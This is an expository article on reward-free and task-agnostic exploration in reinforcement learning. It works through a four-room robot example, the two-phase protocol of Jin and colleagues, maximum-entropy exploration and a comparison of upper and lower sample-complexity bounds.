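# Reward-free and task-agnostic exploration when the task is unknown or may change

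## Exploring before the task is known

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. Usually the reward is there from the start. A program learning a board game, for example, scores a point for each win and tries actions in order to raise that score. In reward-free exploration, the agent first explores its environment and records what its actions lead to, and only afterwards receives the rule that scores its behaviour. Researchers are interested in this because people often build a machine or gather data before they have decided what they want done, and because they change their minds. Reward-free exploration needs more data than gathering only the information a known task requires. In a physical environment, the agent can also cause damage, since without a task it has no particular reason to leave anything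 alone.

### The decision process and its notation

The theory starts from the episodic Markov decision process, a model of an agent that makes decisions in rounds of fixed length, called episodes. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five parts. The agent can be in any of S states and take any of A actions. The horizon H is the number of steps in an episode. The transition probabilities Pₕ(s′ | s, a) give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s at step h. They depend only on the step and the current state and action, not on earlier ones, which is what "Markov" means. The reward function rₕ(s, a) gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. In this literature a task is just a reward function, so two tasks in the same environment share the states, actions and transitions and differ only in their rewards.

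A small robot makes this concrete. It works in four rooms (S = 4), has two actions, left and right (A = 2), and every episode lasts three steps (H = 3) and begins in the hall. Its wheels slip now and then, so some moves fail:

| Room | "Left" leads to | "Right" leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | workshop | storeroom (0.8) or hall (0.2) |
| Workshop | workshop | workshop |
| Storeroom | hall | cellar (0.9) or storeroom (0.1) |
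| Cellar | cellar | cellar |

A policy is a rule for choosing the robot's action in each room at each step, possibly at random. The value of a policy π, written V^π, is its expected total reward in an episode, and V⋆ is the value of the best policy. In the first task, the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the workshop. The best policy is to go left at once. The robot then gets nothing in the hall and 1 at each of the remaining two steps, so V⋆ = 2.

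Learning from limited data rarely produces the exact best policy, so theorists ask for an ε-optimal one, whose value, averaged over starting states, is at most ε below V⋆. Suppose the robot goes left with probability 0.95 at the first step and otherwise goes right, then goes left if it is still in the hall. Its value is 0.95 × 2 for the episodes in which it first goes left, plus 0.05 × 0.2 × 1 for those in which it first goes right, stays in the hall and still reaches the workshop for the last step. The total is 1.91, which is 0.09 below the optimum, so the policy is 0.1-optimal. Because the reward at each step is at most 1, values range from 0 to H, and how strict an ε of 0.1 is depends on the length of the episode.

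Now suppose a second task gives a reward of 1 for every step in the cellar. The robot can compute the best policy from the table, without exploring further, by working backwards from the end, a method called value iteration. At step 3, the cellar is worth 1 and every other room 0. At step 2, going right from the storeroom is worth 0.9, and both actions in the hall are worth 0 because the cellar is two moves away. At step 1, going right is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and going left is worth 0. So the robot goes right twice, and V⋆ = 0.72.

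### What a single reward leaves unexplored

A learner starts without a table of where its actions lead and has to find this out by experience, which is called exploration. Acting at random is a poor way to explore. Suppose a corridor is twenty moves long, and at each step one of two actions leads forward while the other sends the agent back to the entrance. An agent that chooses by coin flip will get through in a single run of twenty moves about once in a million tries. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nearly all the standard algorithms then in practical use relied on this kind of randomness, while methods that steer the agent towards states it has seldom visited provably need only a reasonable amount of data.

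Even a good explorer stops exploring once its task gives it no reason to continue. The robot with the workshop task knows it can be rewarded on at most two steps. Once it has learned that left reliably leads to the workshop, nothing behind the other door can improve its score, and an efficient learner will leave that door shut. If its owner then switches to the cellar task, the robot has no data on the storeroom or the cellar, so it can't tell whether right leads to the cellar or back to the hall. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) makes the general point that data an agent gathers while pursuing one task may include too little from regions that don't matter for that task but do matter for another.

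Online learning always involves a trade-off between exploration, which brings knowledge, and exploitation, which uses that knowledge to earn reward. If the workshop is all that will ever count, the learner is right to leave the right-hand door shut. Doing so is a mistake only if the task can change.

### From unrewarded rats to a two-phase protocol

Psychologists studied the same question in animals. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett coined the term "latent learning" for learning that takes place without reward and shows only when there is a reason to use it. In the best-known experiment, published in 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze of fourteen T-shaped junctions. One group always found food at the end and made steadily fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found none for the first ten days and performed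 much like the second group, then found food on the eleventh. By the next day these rats made about as few errors as those that had always been fed, showing that they had learned the maze during the ten days without food.

The experiment shows that rats can learn useful things about a maze before any reward gives them a reason to use that knowledge. They may still have had some motive, such as getting out of the maze. A maze with one route to one exit is also easy to prepare for, whereas reward-free exploration must prepare an agent for a reward placed anywhere.

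R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, can be adapted to explore without a reward. The original algorithm assumes that any state the agent has not yet tried often enough gives the highest possible reward. Jin and colleagues analyzed a version without the real reward, in which familiar states receive a reward of 0 and unfamiliar ones receive 1. The agent seeks out unfamiliar states, and its data eventually support planning for any reward. The guarantee is weak, however, because the number of episodes in their analysis grows with 1/ε³. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes a thousand times the data, compared with a hundred times for the better methods.

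What Jin and colleagues added in 2020 was a precise protocol and a way to keep score. It has two phases.

In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes of H steps each. Before each episode it picks a policy, which may depend on everything it has seen so far. It records the states it visits and the actions it takes, but receives no rewards. In the planning phase, the agent receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary to make it fail, and must compute a near-optimal policy from its records without further interaction with the environment. The performance measure is K, the number of exploration episodes the agent needs to succeed with probability at least 1 − p, for some small p fixed beforehand.

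During exploration, the robot would go through the right-hand door many times. Suppose it goes right twice in each of 50 episodes, reaching the storeroom in 42 of them and the cellar in 37. It estimates the chance of reaching the storeroom as 0.84 and the chance of getting from there to the cellar as 0.88, against true values of 0.8 and 0.9. Its estimate of the cellar task's value is 0.74, and the true value is 0.72. The same counts, together with data from some trips to the left, can be used for the workshop task or for a third task that rewards time in the storeroom. Methods that first estimate the transitions and then plan generally allow this kind of reuse. Chen and colleagues note that an estimated model can often be used to solve new tasks without further interaction with the environment.

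The ban on further interaction has two benefits, though it may look artificial because a real robot can usually collect more data. First, theorists can measure the total amount of exploration with a single number and bound it from above and below. Second, the guarantee covers any number of reward functions at once, including ones chosen after seeing how the agent behaved under earlier ones. This is useful because designers often write a reward, dislike the behaviour it produces, and write another. An ordinary learner would have to gather new data each time.

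The planning phase alone is offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't add to them. Offline methods work well when the records cover enough of the environment, but according to Jin and colleagues, they lacked guidance on how to obtain such records. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the theory, Steier (2025) explains that an offline learner has to accept whatever coverage its records happen to have, while a reward-free explorer is responsible for deliberately building that coverage.

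### One task, a list of tasks, any task

How widely an agent must explore depends on what it knows about the task while exploring, and there are separate theories for three cases.

With one known task, the agent has the reward function from the beginning. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, which theorists call best policy identification when only the final policy counts and the reward earned along the way does not. In reward-free exploration in the strict sense, the reward could be any function. Between these two cases, the reward comes from a finite set fixed before exploration begins, and the agent has to be ready for every member of it. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, call this reward-agnostic exploration. They require the size of the set to be at most polynomial in S, A and H, and treat one known task as a set of size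 one.

An agent needs less data to prepare for a fixed list of rewards, even a long one, than for every possible reward. Any estimate of the transition probabilities contains errors, and someone free to choose any reward can choose the one for which those errors matter most. Rewards fixed beforehand can't be chosen in this way. Jin and colleagues left open whether an agent would need less data to prepare for a reward that is fixed in advance but hidden from it, and Zhang and colleagues showed in the same year that it would.

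"Task-agnostic" has a narrow and a broad sense. Zhang and colleagues use it for a setting with N tasks in which, after exploration, the agent sees only sampled rewards for the transitions it has recorded, never the reward functions. Other authors use it for the whole field. Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025), in *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration*, apply it to any exploration without prior access to the task, and add that a popular approach is to make the agent spread its visits over the states as evenly as possible. The broad sense is more useful, since the case with a finite list of tasks already has a clear name, "reward-agnostic". *Task-agnostic exploration* then covers all exploration that is not directed by a single known task, including the reward-agnostic and reward-free cases.

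Zhang and colleagues rank their setting as harder than the reward-free one, while Ridel and Cohen rank reward-agnostic exploration as easier. Both rankings are right because the two settings differ. Each has a finite list of tasks, which makes the problem easier. But Zhang and colleagues' agent must also estimate each reward function from samples, and with enough tasks this takes more samples than learning the transitions. Ridel and Cohen's agent is given the full reward function, so it avoids this added difficulty.

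### A task that arrives late, and a task that is replaced

An agent can lack the right knowledge for two reasons. It may have explored without a goal because the task came later, in which case its data is broad if it explored well. Or its original task may have been replaced, in which case its data is skewed toward the old task. The robot with the workshop habit is in the second situation. Its data on the hall and the workshop is still accurate if the building hasn't changed, and its only problem is the data it hasn't collected.

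Methods differ in whether the agent may still explore once the task is known. The protocol of Jin and colleagues allows no exploration after the reward is revealed, so the agent must rely on the data it has already collected. Work on neural networks usually allows some. The usual approach, which *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows, first trains an agent without rewards and then fine-tunes it on a particular task with a limited amount of further interaction. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) trains the agent to explore by having it practise on goals it sets for itself, so that it can learn an unfamiliar task over several episodes. Pappalardo's reason is that when the range of possible tasks is broad enough, no agent can solve all of them at the first attempt.

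If an agent can explore again once the task is known, the early phase only has to give it a decent starting point, provided it can get the missing knowledge quickly. An agent that cannot explore later needs early data on every part of the environment that might matter. The robot could learn what it needs about the cellar in a few dozen episodes. In the corridor of twenty moves, an agent that only acts at random when the new task arrives would need about a million episodes, so being allowed to explore later would help it very little.

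Steier gives three practical cases. An engineer may want one robot arm to do dozens of manipulation jobs without exploring afresh for each. A regulator may need to judge a system by several safety criteria after the data have been collected. Researchers may want to reanalyse clinical trial data for secondary outcomes that nobody specified when designing the trial. The robot arm fits the theory best, because the engineer controls the exploration and can plan it for many jobs. By contrast, a regulator usually inherits logs from a system that was performing its own task, and a trial assigns patients to a few treatments and does not sample everything a doctor could do. Both cases call for data that can serve objectives chosen later, but neither includes an exploration phase designed to collect it. Steier adds that ordinary learning is more efficient if the agent will only ever face a single known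 reward, and that exploring first is justified by many tasks or by a reward that people will revise along the way.

The same question now arises for agents built on language models, whose environments are collections of documents and software tools. In *Studying Without a Syllabus*, Samuel, Ursekar and S. (2026) gave one system a fixed budget to study such an environment before any task existed and to prepare aids, such as indices and scripts, for a second, unchanging model that would do the work. With these aids, the second model needed fewer attempts to reach a given score, but a larger study budget did not reliably improve its results.

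## How covering an environment prepares an agent for any task

The two-phase protocol doesn't specify how an agent with no reward should choose its policies. Jin and colleagues solve this by giving the agent a separate artificial reward for each situation it may need to know about. Each reward turns part of the exploration problem into ordinary reinforcement learning, for which good algorithms already exist.

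### Learning to reach every state

For a chosen state and step, such as the storeroom at step 3, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. Its total reward for an episode is then 1 if it gets there on time and 0 if it doesn't, so the value of a policy is its probability of success. For the robot, the best policy is to go right twice, which succeeds 24% of the time (0.8 × 0.1 for reaching the storeroom and then slipping, plus 0.2 × 0.8 for slipping in the hall and then reaching the storeroom).

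The agent practises on this reward for N₀ episodes with a standard learning algorithm and keeps every policy it tried. It then changes each policy so that, on reaching the target state at the target step, the agent picks any of its actions with equal probability. It does this because it has learned from the artificial reward how to get there, but not what each action does next. The agent repeats the procedure for all S × H pairs of state and step. The robot has twelve such pairs, and it wastes its practice on four of them, such as the cellar at step 2, because no policy can reach them.

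After practising on every pair, the agent collects its data by running N episodes, each with a stored policy drawn at random. It leaves the practice episodes out of this data because the proof needs independent episodes that all come from the same random procedure. Jin and colleagues set N₀ and N in advance by formula, but a later algorithm by Kaufmann and colleagues uses the data it collects to determine when to stop.

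The agent then estimates the transition probabilities by counting, as the robot did with its 50 episodes. Once it receives a reward function, it plans as if these estimates were exact, using value iteration or any other planner that works when the transitions are known.

The amount of practice needed depends heavily on the learning algorithm. Jin and colleagues want the stored policies to reach each target, on average, at least half as often as the best possible policy. If the best policy reaches a state once in a thousand episodes, the stored policies' average success rate must be within one in two thousand of the best. With a typical learner, the error after N₀ episodes shrinks in proportion to 1/√N₀ however small the reward, so for a target that the best policy reaches with probability δ, the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to 1/δ². Jin and colleagues instead use EULER, an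 algorithm Andrea Zanette and Emma Brunskill published in 2019. Its error is also smaller when the best attainable value is small, shrinking roughly as √(δ/N₀), so the number of episodes needed grows only in proportion to 1/δ.

### States too rare to matter

Some states are impossible or nearly impossible to reach, so no learner can find out much about them with a practical amount of exploration. Jin and colleagues therefore call a state s *δ-significant* at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ, and they guarantee good data only for significant states.

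Their example has five states. The agent starts in s₀ and, after its first move, stays permanently in the state it reaches. No action leads to s₄. The agent's best chance of reaching s₂ is 10⁻⁶, by taking the second of its two actions. s₁ and s₃ are easy to reach. With δ set to 10⁻⁵, s₁ and s₃ are significant and s₂ and s₄ are not.

An agent would need about a million episodes to see s₂ once, and it loses almost nothing by not exploring it. Even if an adversary put all the reward in s₂, the best policy would get there once in a million episodes and collect at most H each time, so V⋆ would be at most H × 10⁻⁶. Every policy would then be near-optimal, including one from an agent that knows nothing about s₂.

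The same reasoning bounds the total loss from insignificant states. At each step there are at most S of them, any policy reaches each with probability below δ, and a mistake there loses at most H in reward. Summed over H steps, the loss is at most H²Sδ. Jin and colleagues set δ = ε/(2SH²), so the neglected states account for at most half of the permitted error. For the robot with ε = 0.1, δ is about 0.0014, or one episode in 720. All eight reachable pairs of room and step are well above this threshold. The rarest, the hall at step 2, can be reached in one episode out of five.

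The argument needs the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. If reaching s₂ meant that the robot set fire to the building, and the owner counted this as a million times worse than an ordinary failure, a one-in-a-million chance of reaching s₂ would matter a great deal.

### The coverage guarantee

μₕ(s, a) is the probability that, in a recorded episode, the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. The guarantee is that, with high probability, for every significant state s and every action a, no policy reaches s at step h and takes a with probability greater than 2SAH · μₕ(s, a).

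Each factor comes from one part of the algorithm. The factor of 2 arises because the stored policies reach their target at least half as often as the best policy would. Choosing an action at random on arrival contributes a factor of A, since each action gets only 1/A of the visits on average. Drawing at random from the policies for S × H targets contributes a factor of SH, because in the worst case only one target's policies ever reach a given state.

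For the robot, 2SAH is 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 48. A policy built for the cellar task goes right from the storeroom at step 2 in 80% of its episodes, so at least one recorded episode in 60 (0.8/48) must contain that move. The actual share would be much higher. If practice had found the best policy for each target, it would be at least one in six, because the policies aimed at the storeroom and the cellar overlap.

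The guarantee is more impressive in the corridor of twenty moves. The corridor has 21 positions and two actions, and the agent needs 21 steps to walk to the end and act there, so 2SAH is 1,764. Because the best policy reaches the end every time, the recorded episodes must include each action at the end at least once in 1,764 episodes on average. An agent that chooses each action at random reaches the end about once in a million episodes.

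### Why coverage is enough

Ridel and Cohen give a short argument that data with good coverage let the agent plan well. They start from an idealised explorer that already knows the transitions and only has to pick the best distribution of visits.

Let μ^π(s, a, h) be the probability that an agent following policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. The exploration policy is the one whose visit probabilities μ⋆ maximize Σ log μ⋆(s, a, h), summed over every reachable combination of state, action and step. Doubling any visit probability adds the same amount to this sum, whether from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 0.1 to 0.2. If any reachable combination has probability zero, the sum is minus infinity, so the chosen policy has some chance of visiting all of them.

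Now suppose the explorer hands a small fraction α of its episodes over to some other policy π. Each visit probability changes from μ⋆ to μ⋆ + α(μ^π − μ⋆), and for small α its logarithm changes by about α(μ^π/μ⋆ − 1). Since μ⋆ was the best choice, these changes cannot add up to more than zero. There are SAH terms, and moving the −1s to the other side gives

Σ μ^π(s, a, h) / μ⋆(s, a, h) ≤ SAH, for every policy π.

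The robot is a small example of this. If it goes right from the hall with probability q, then at step 2 it is in the workshop with probability 1 − q, the storeroom with probability 0.8q and the hall with probability 0.2q. The sum of the logarithms of these three probabilities is largest at q = 2/3. With that explorer, a policy that always goes left has one non-zero ratio, 1 ÷ 1/3 = 3. A policy that always goes right has two, 0.8 ÷ 0.533 and 0.2 ÷ 0.133, which also add up to 3, the number of rooms. If the explorer had gone left and right equally often, the second policy's ratios would have added up to 4. Maximizing the sum of logarithms sends the explorer right twice as often as left because going right can lead to two rooms instead of one.

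The next step turns the ratios into an error in value. The agent collects N episodes with the ideal explorer, estimates the transitions by counting, and uses the estimates to predict the value of some policy π. Its prediction is wrong to the extent that π goes through places where the estimates are wrong. A standard result, the value difference lemma, makes this exact: the error in value is at most the sum, over all states, actions and steps, of how often π goes there times how much the estimation error there matters. An estimate from n samples is typically off by about 1/√n, and the agent has about Nμ⋆ samples of each combination. So the error is at most about

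Σ μ^π × √(1/(Nμ⋆)).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a sum of products by the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of another. Splitting μ^π into √μ^π × √μ^π and applying it gives

Σ √μ^π × √(μ^π/(Nμ⋆)) ≤ √(Σ μ^π) × √((1/N) Σ μ^π/μ⋆) ≤ √H × √(SAH/N) = √(SAH²/N).

The first square root is √H because the visit probabilities add up to 1 at each of the H steps. The second uses the bound on the ratios. A policy's value could be badly mispredicted only if the policy spent much of its time where there is little data, and the bound on the ratios rules this out for every policy. Setting the result equal to ε gives N = SAH²/ε², leaving out constants and logarithms. For the robot with ε = 0.1, that is 7,200 episodes.

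An agent that predicts every policy's value to within e loses at most 2e by choosing the policy with the highest predicted value. That policy's true value is at most e below its predicted value. Its predicted value is at least that of the optimal policy, whose predicted value is at most e below its true value, V⋆. Jin and colleagues use the same argument with e = ε and allow a further ε for an approximate planner, so the total loss is at most 3ε.

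A real agent cannot compute μ⋆, because it doesn't know the transitions. Ridel and Cohen approximate it by giving each combination of state, action and step an artificial reward of 1/(c + n), where n is the number of visits so far and c is a constant that limits the reward's size. After t episodes n is roughly tμ, so the reward is roughly proportional to 1/μ, which is the slope of log μ. An agent that keeps maximizing this changing reward therefore moves towards the largest sum of logarithms. Their algorithm does this in a single run and returns the average of all the policies it used, whereas the algorithm of Jin and colleagues starts learning from scratch for each of the S × H targets. The resulting data satisfy the bound on the ratios, up to logarithmic factors, for every combination the explorer visits often enough, and any policy spends very little of its time on the others.

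### From one reward to every reward

The sketch has a gap in its claim that an estimate from n samples is off by about 1/√n. This holds for a reward chosen before the agent collected its data, but in the reward-free setting, someone may choose the reward after seeing the data.

An agent tries an action 2,500 times, and each time the action leads to one of 100 rooms with equal probability. Each room comes up about 25 times, give or take 5. If someone chose beforehand which 50 rooms carry a reward of 1, the true value of the action is 0.5 and the agent's estimate is typically off by 0.01, because the errors from rooms that came up too often and too seldom largely cancel out. If they choose after seeing the counts and reward the rooms that came up too often, the errors add up. The true value is still about 0.5, but the agent's estimate is about 0.58, eight times as far off. With n tries and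 S possible next states, the error can grow from about √(1/n) to about √(S/n).

A guarantee for all rewards has to cover this worst case. To do this, Jin and colleagues prove that the estimated transitions are accurate for every assignment of future value to states at once. They lay a fine grid over these assignments and make sure the estimate is accurate at each grid point. The number of points grows exponentially with S, but the data needed for accuracy at all of them grows only with the logarithm of that number, and so in proportion to S.

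In Ridel and Cohen's algorithm, the agent plans pessimistically once the reward arrives, subtracting from each action's estimated value a penalty that is larger the less often it tried that action. If the reward comes from a fixed list, the penalty contains the logarithm of the list's length. If the reward can be anything, the penalty instead has a factor of S under the square root, and the number of episodes needed grows by the same factor.

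The sketch is also too optimistic because it treats the future reward at stake after each move as at most 1, when it can be as much as H. Its total of SAH²/ε² episodes is therefore a factor of H below the proven minimum for a single known task when transitions may differ from step to step. The sketch still explains why coverage works.

### Spreading visits evenly

Before reward-free exploration had a formal definition, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) asked in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* what an agent without a reward could usefully learn to do. One of their proposals was to visit all states as evenly as possible. They measured evenness by entropy, −Σ d(s) log d(s), where d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal.

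Their algorithm builds a mixture of policies. In each round, the agent estimates how often the mixture visits each state, assigns higher rewards to rarely visited states, plans a policy for those rewards, and adds it to the mixture with a small weight. They prove that after enough rounds the entropy is within ε of the highest possible. The number of rounds needed grows with the number of states and with 1/ε².

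Maximizing entropy is a weaker goal than maximizing the sum of logarithms. Entropy weights each state's logarithm by how often the agent visits that state, so a rarely visited state hardly counts. Suppose a robot starts in a hall and has one move. The left door leads to one of 100 rooms at random. The right door leads to a vault one time in ten, and otherwise the robot stays in the hall. Nine in ten attempts at the vault add to the time spent in the hall, where the robot already spends half its time. Measured over both steps of the episode, the mixture with the highest entropy tries the right door about once in 10¹⁹ episodes, while the mixture with the largest sum of logarithms tries it about once in 100. If the owner later puts the reward in the vault, only the robot that maximized the sum of logarithms has any data on it.

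Hazan and colleagues were aware of the difference. They also describe an objective that gives every state's logarithm the same weight, which they say may be "more aggressive" in forcing uniform coverage. Jin and colleagues analyse this version and conclude that a policy that maximised it exactly would cover the environment about as well as their own algorithm does. But the algorithm for maximising it only comes within some error of the maximum. One state's logarithm makes up only 1/S of the average, so a policy can visit one state far too rarely and still score almost as well as the best. To rule that out, the agent has to reduce the error to about 1/S. The number of episodes grows with S² and with the cube of one over the error, so at that error it grows as S² × S³ = S⁵. Doubling the number of states therefore multiplies the number of episodes by 32.

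Ridel and Cohen cite this as showing that maximum-entropy exploration requires a number of episodes that scales with S⁵. Jin and colleagues show only that this scaling is sufficient, and they add that a sharper analysis might reduce it.

Later work has reduced the number of episodes needed to maximise entropy. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as a game between a forecaster, which predicts where the agent will go, and a sampler, which is rewarded more for going where the forecaster thought it unlikely to go. Each round takes a single episode, while the earlier method had to estimate the whole distribution of visits every time. With a further refinement, the leading term in the number of episodes grows with S, whereas reward-free exploration cannot do better than S². Here ε measures a shortfall in entropy, not reward,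 so only the growth with S is comparable. The result still fits the vault example, in that spreading visits evenly is easier than preparing for any reward.

The result depends on how entropy is defined. Tiapkin and colleagues compute the entropy of state–action pairs separately at each step and add the results, so time spent in the hall at the start no longer counts against returning there later. Under their definition, the robot would go through the right-hand door in about one in ten episodes. They also study the entropy of whole trajectories, which is easier to maximise. But when each action's outcome is deterministic, the policy that maximises it chooses actions uniformly at random, so in the twenty-move corridor it behaves just like the coin-flipping agent.

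Researchers still train agents to maximise entropy before a task exists. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026) compute an entropy-maximising policy through repeated updates similar to value iteration, without repeatedly running the policy to see which states it visits. They tested the method in small, deterministic grid worlds, which lack the kind of randomness that makes the vault hard to cover.

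### What the theory assumes

These guarantees all apply to environments with a finite number of states that the agent can tell apart and revisit. The agent learns by counting how often it has taken each action in each state, but a robot with a camera may never see the same image twice, so its counts would never exceed 1. Jin and colleagues list the extension to such environments as an open problem, and Ridel and Cohen restrict their analysis to the finite case.

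The agent also starts over after every episode. The robot in the four rooms can't leave the cellar once it enters, but it begins the next episode back in the hall, so a wrong turn never wastes more than three steps. In a real building, someone would have to carry it upstairs, and the number of episodes would measure that person's work as well as the robot's.

This setting also assumes that nothing the agent does has lasting effects. The transitions are the same in every episode, and if a robot knocks over a shelf, the shelf is standing again when the next episode begins. This assumption matters because the algorithm of Jin and colleagues deliberately takes the agent to every state it can reach and has it try every action there, including dangerous states and actions that anyone with a task in mind would avoid.

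Finally, the owner must be able to express the task as a reward on the recorded states, actions and steps. The agent doesn't need the reward as a formula. Jin and colleagues note that an agent that can only observe rewards as it acts already visits every significant state and action often enough during exploration to learn the rewards. But if the records contain only which room the robot was in, no reward function on them can depend on how quiet it was. A reward for visiting both the storeroom and the cellar in one episode doesn't fit either, because it depends on where the robot has been as well as where it is. The owner would have to add that history to the definition of a state before exploration began, so they would need to know by then that such tasks might come up.

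## How much more data an agent needs when the task is unknown

To be ready for any task, an agent has to learn about parts of its environment that the eventual task may never involve. Theorists count the exploration episodes this takes and prove upper and lower bounds on that number. An upper bound is a number of episodes that is enough for a particular algorithm in every environment of a given size. A lower bound is a number that no algorithm can go below in the hardest environment of that size. Where the two bounds match, the number of episodes needed in the worst case is known up to constant and logarithmic factors.

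### The bounds side by side

For one known task, the amount of data needed is of order SAH³/ε². Domingues and colleagues proved in 2021 that no algorithm can improve on this order, and the MVP algorithm achieves it for every ε.

When the task could be anything, the 2020 algorithm of Jin and colleagues needs S²AH⁵/ε² episodes plus another S⁴AH⁷/ε. In 2021 Kaufmann and colleagues reduced this to S²AH⁴/ε², and Ménard and colleagues reduced it to S²AH³/ε² with an exploration bonus that falls faster as visits accumulate. Jin and colleagues had also shown that at least S²AH²/ε² episodes are necessary, even if the transitions are the same at every step. In *Minimax-optimal reward-agnostic exploration in reinforcement learning* (2024), Li, Yan and colleagues conjectured that transitions which differ from step to step add another factor of H to this lower bound, and Ridel and Cohen proved it in 2026.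 So S²AH³/ε² episodes are both sufficient and necessary, which is S times as many as a known task needs.

Preparing for a finite list of tasks falls somewhere between preparing for one known task and preparing for any possible task. UCBZero, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, prepares for N tasks without seeing any of them. Li and colleagues, like Ridel and Cohen, assume a list of polynomial length, and their agents also explore without using the tasks on it. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent the M reward functions on the list to use while it explores.

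The table leaves out constants and logarithms, except for the logarithm of the number of tasks. Its last column is for an environment with 100 states, ten actions, ten steps per episode and ε = 0.2.

| What the agent prepares for | Result | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known task | Domingues and colleagues, MVP (tight) | SAH³/ε² | 2.5 × 10⁷ |
| M tasks, known while exploring | Chen and Zhang | SAH³ log M/ε² | 2.5 × 10⁷ × log M |
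| N hidden tasks | Zhang and colleagues, UCBZero | SAH⁵ log N/ε² | 2.5 × 10⁹ × log N |
| A hidden list of polynomial length | Li and colleagues | SAH³/ε² + S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| A hidden list of polynomial length | Ridel and Cohen | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Any task | Jin and colleagues | S²AH⁵/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Any task | Kaufmann and colleagues | S²AH⁴/ε² | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Any task | Ménard and colleagues; lower bound by Ridel and Cohen (tight) | S²AH³/ε² | 2.5 × 10⁹ |

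In the example, the agent needs 25 million episodes for one known task and 2.5 billion to prepare for any task. Reward-free exploration therefore saves data only once it replaces about 100 separate explorations, one for each task. That figure assumes that the agent starts afresh every time. If it keeps its old data, each new task may need fewer than 25 million episodes, and reward-free exploration would then save data only over a larger number of tasks.

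### Where the extra factor of S comes from

The hardest environment in Ridel and Cohen's proof shows where each factor in the formula comes from. The agent can wait at the start for as many steps as it likes, then moves deterministically through branching corridors to one of many doors. Its action there sends it at random to one of many final rooms, where it stays until the episode ends.

Each combination of door, action and arrival time is a separate gamble, because the transitions may change from step to step. There are about S × A × H of these gambles, or 10,000 in the example, and the agent can try only one per episode.

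Suppose first that the agent knows the task. If the good final rooms give a reward of 1 per step, a gamble can yield a total reward of up to 10. To estimate a gamble's average total reward to within 0.2, the agent needs about (10/0.2)² = 2,500 tries. Trying each of the 10,000 gambles 2,500 times takes 25 million episodes, as in the table.

Without a task, the agent can't reduce a gamble to a single average payoff. If the owner may reward any set of final rooms, the estimation errors can add up instead of cancelling out, making the total error up to √S times as large. To offset this, the agent needs S times as many tries, here 250,000 for each gamble instead of 2,500.

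The agent has to choose well for every reward. If the owner gave it one reward after another, its choices would together reveal exactly which rooms each action favours. The agent must therefore have learned this during exploration.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the lower bound of Jin and colleagues uses at least exp(S) possible rewards, which is about 3 × 10⁴³ for 100 states. With fewer rewards, the agent needs less data. Chen and Zhang prove a lower bound of SAH³/ε² times the smaller of log M and S, where M is the number of possible rewards. For 100 states, this bound is about 14 times larger for a million tasks than for a single task, and it becomes 100 times larger only when there are about 3 × 10⁴³ tasks.

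Ridel and Cohen's bound holds under some mild conditions. For episodes of ten steps or more, ε can be at most 0.2, so the example just qualifies. The number of actions also can't be much smaller than the logarithm of the number of states. The bound applies even to an algorithm that succeeds only half the time.

### What a finite list saves

When ε is small enough, an agent with a long list of tasks does almost as well as an agent with one known task, as we would expect if the list requires only logarithmically more data. In the example it doesn't, for two reasons.

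For every action in every state at every step, UCBZero estimates how much there is still to learn from that point on. All estimates start at H, and the agent always takes the action with the highest one. After each move, it replaces that action's estimate with a weighted average of the old estimate and a new value, which is the highest estimate in the state it has reached plus a bonus that shrinks as 1/√t after t visits. The weight on the new value is (H + 1)/(H + t), so with ten steps per episode (H = 10) it is 0.55 on the tenth visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. These updates pass the estimates backwards from state to state, so the agent heads for unfamiliar places several moves away.

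When the tasks arrive, the agent replays its records in order and applies the same rule with rewards added and a smaller bonus. It never builds a table of transitions. One run of UCBZero can also learn to reach every state at every step, S × H tasks in all, if the amount of data is multiplied by a factor of log(SH). That factor is about 7 in the example, where the algorithm of Jin and colleagues needs 1,000 separate rounds of learning.

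Zhang and colleagues derived UCBZero from UCB-H, an algorithm for one known task, by setting all the rewards to zero. The two have the same bound apart from a factor of log N, so on this measure the agent loses nothing else by ignoring the reward while it explores. They conclude that exploiting what one knows doesn't necessarily speed up learning and may only be useful when reward earned along the way counts. But UCB-H's bound is H² times the minimum for one task, and UCBZero inherits this factor. In the example H² and S are both 100, so UCBZero needs 2.5 billion episodes times log N, which is no better than preparing for any task. UCBZero would help in an environment with many more states and equally short episodes. With 10,000 states and 100 tasks, it needs about 1.2 × 10¹² episodes, while preparing for any task needs 2.5 × 10¹³.

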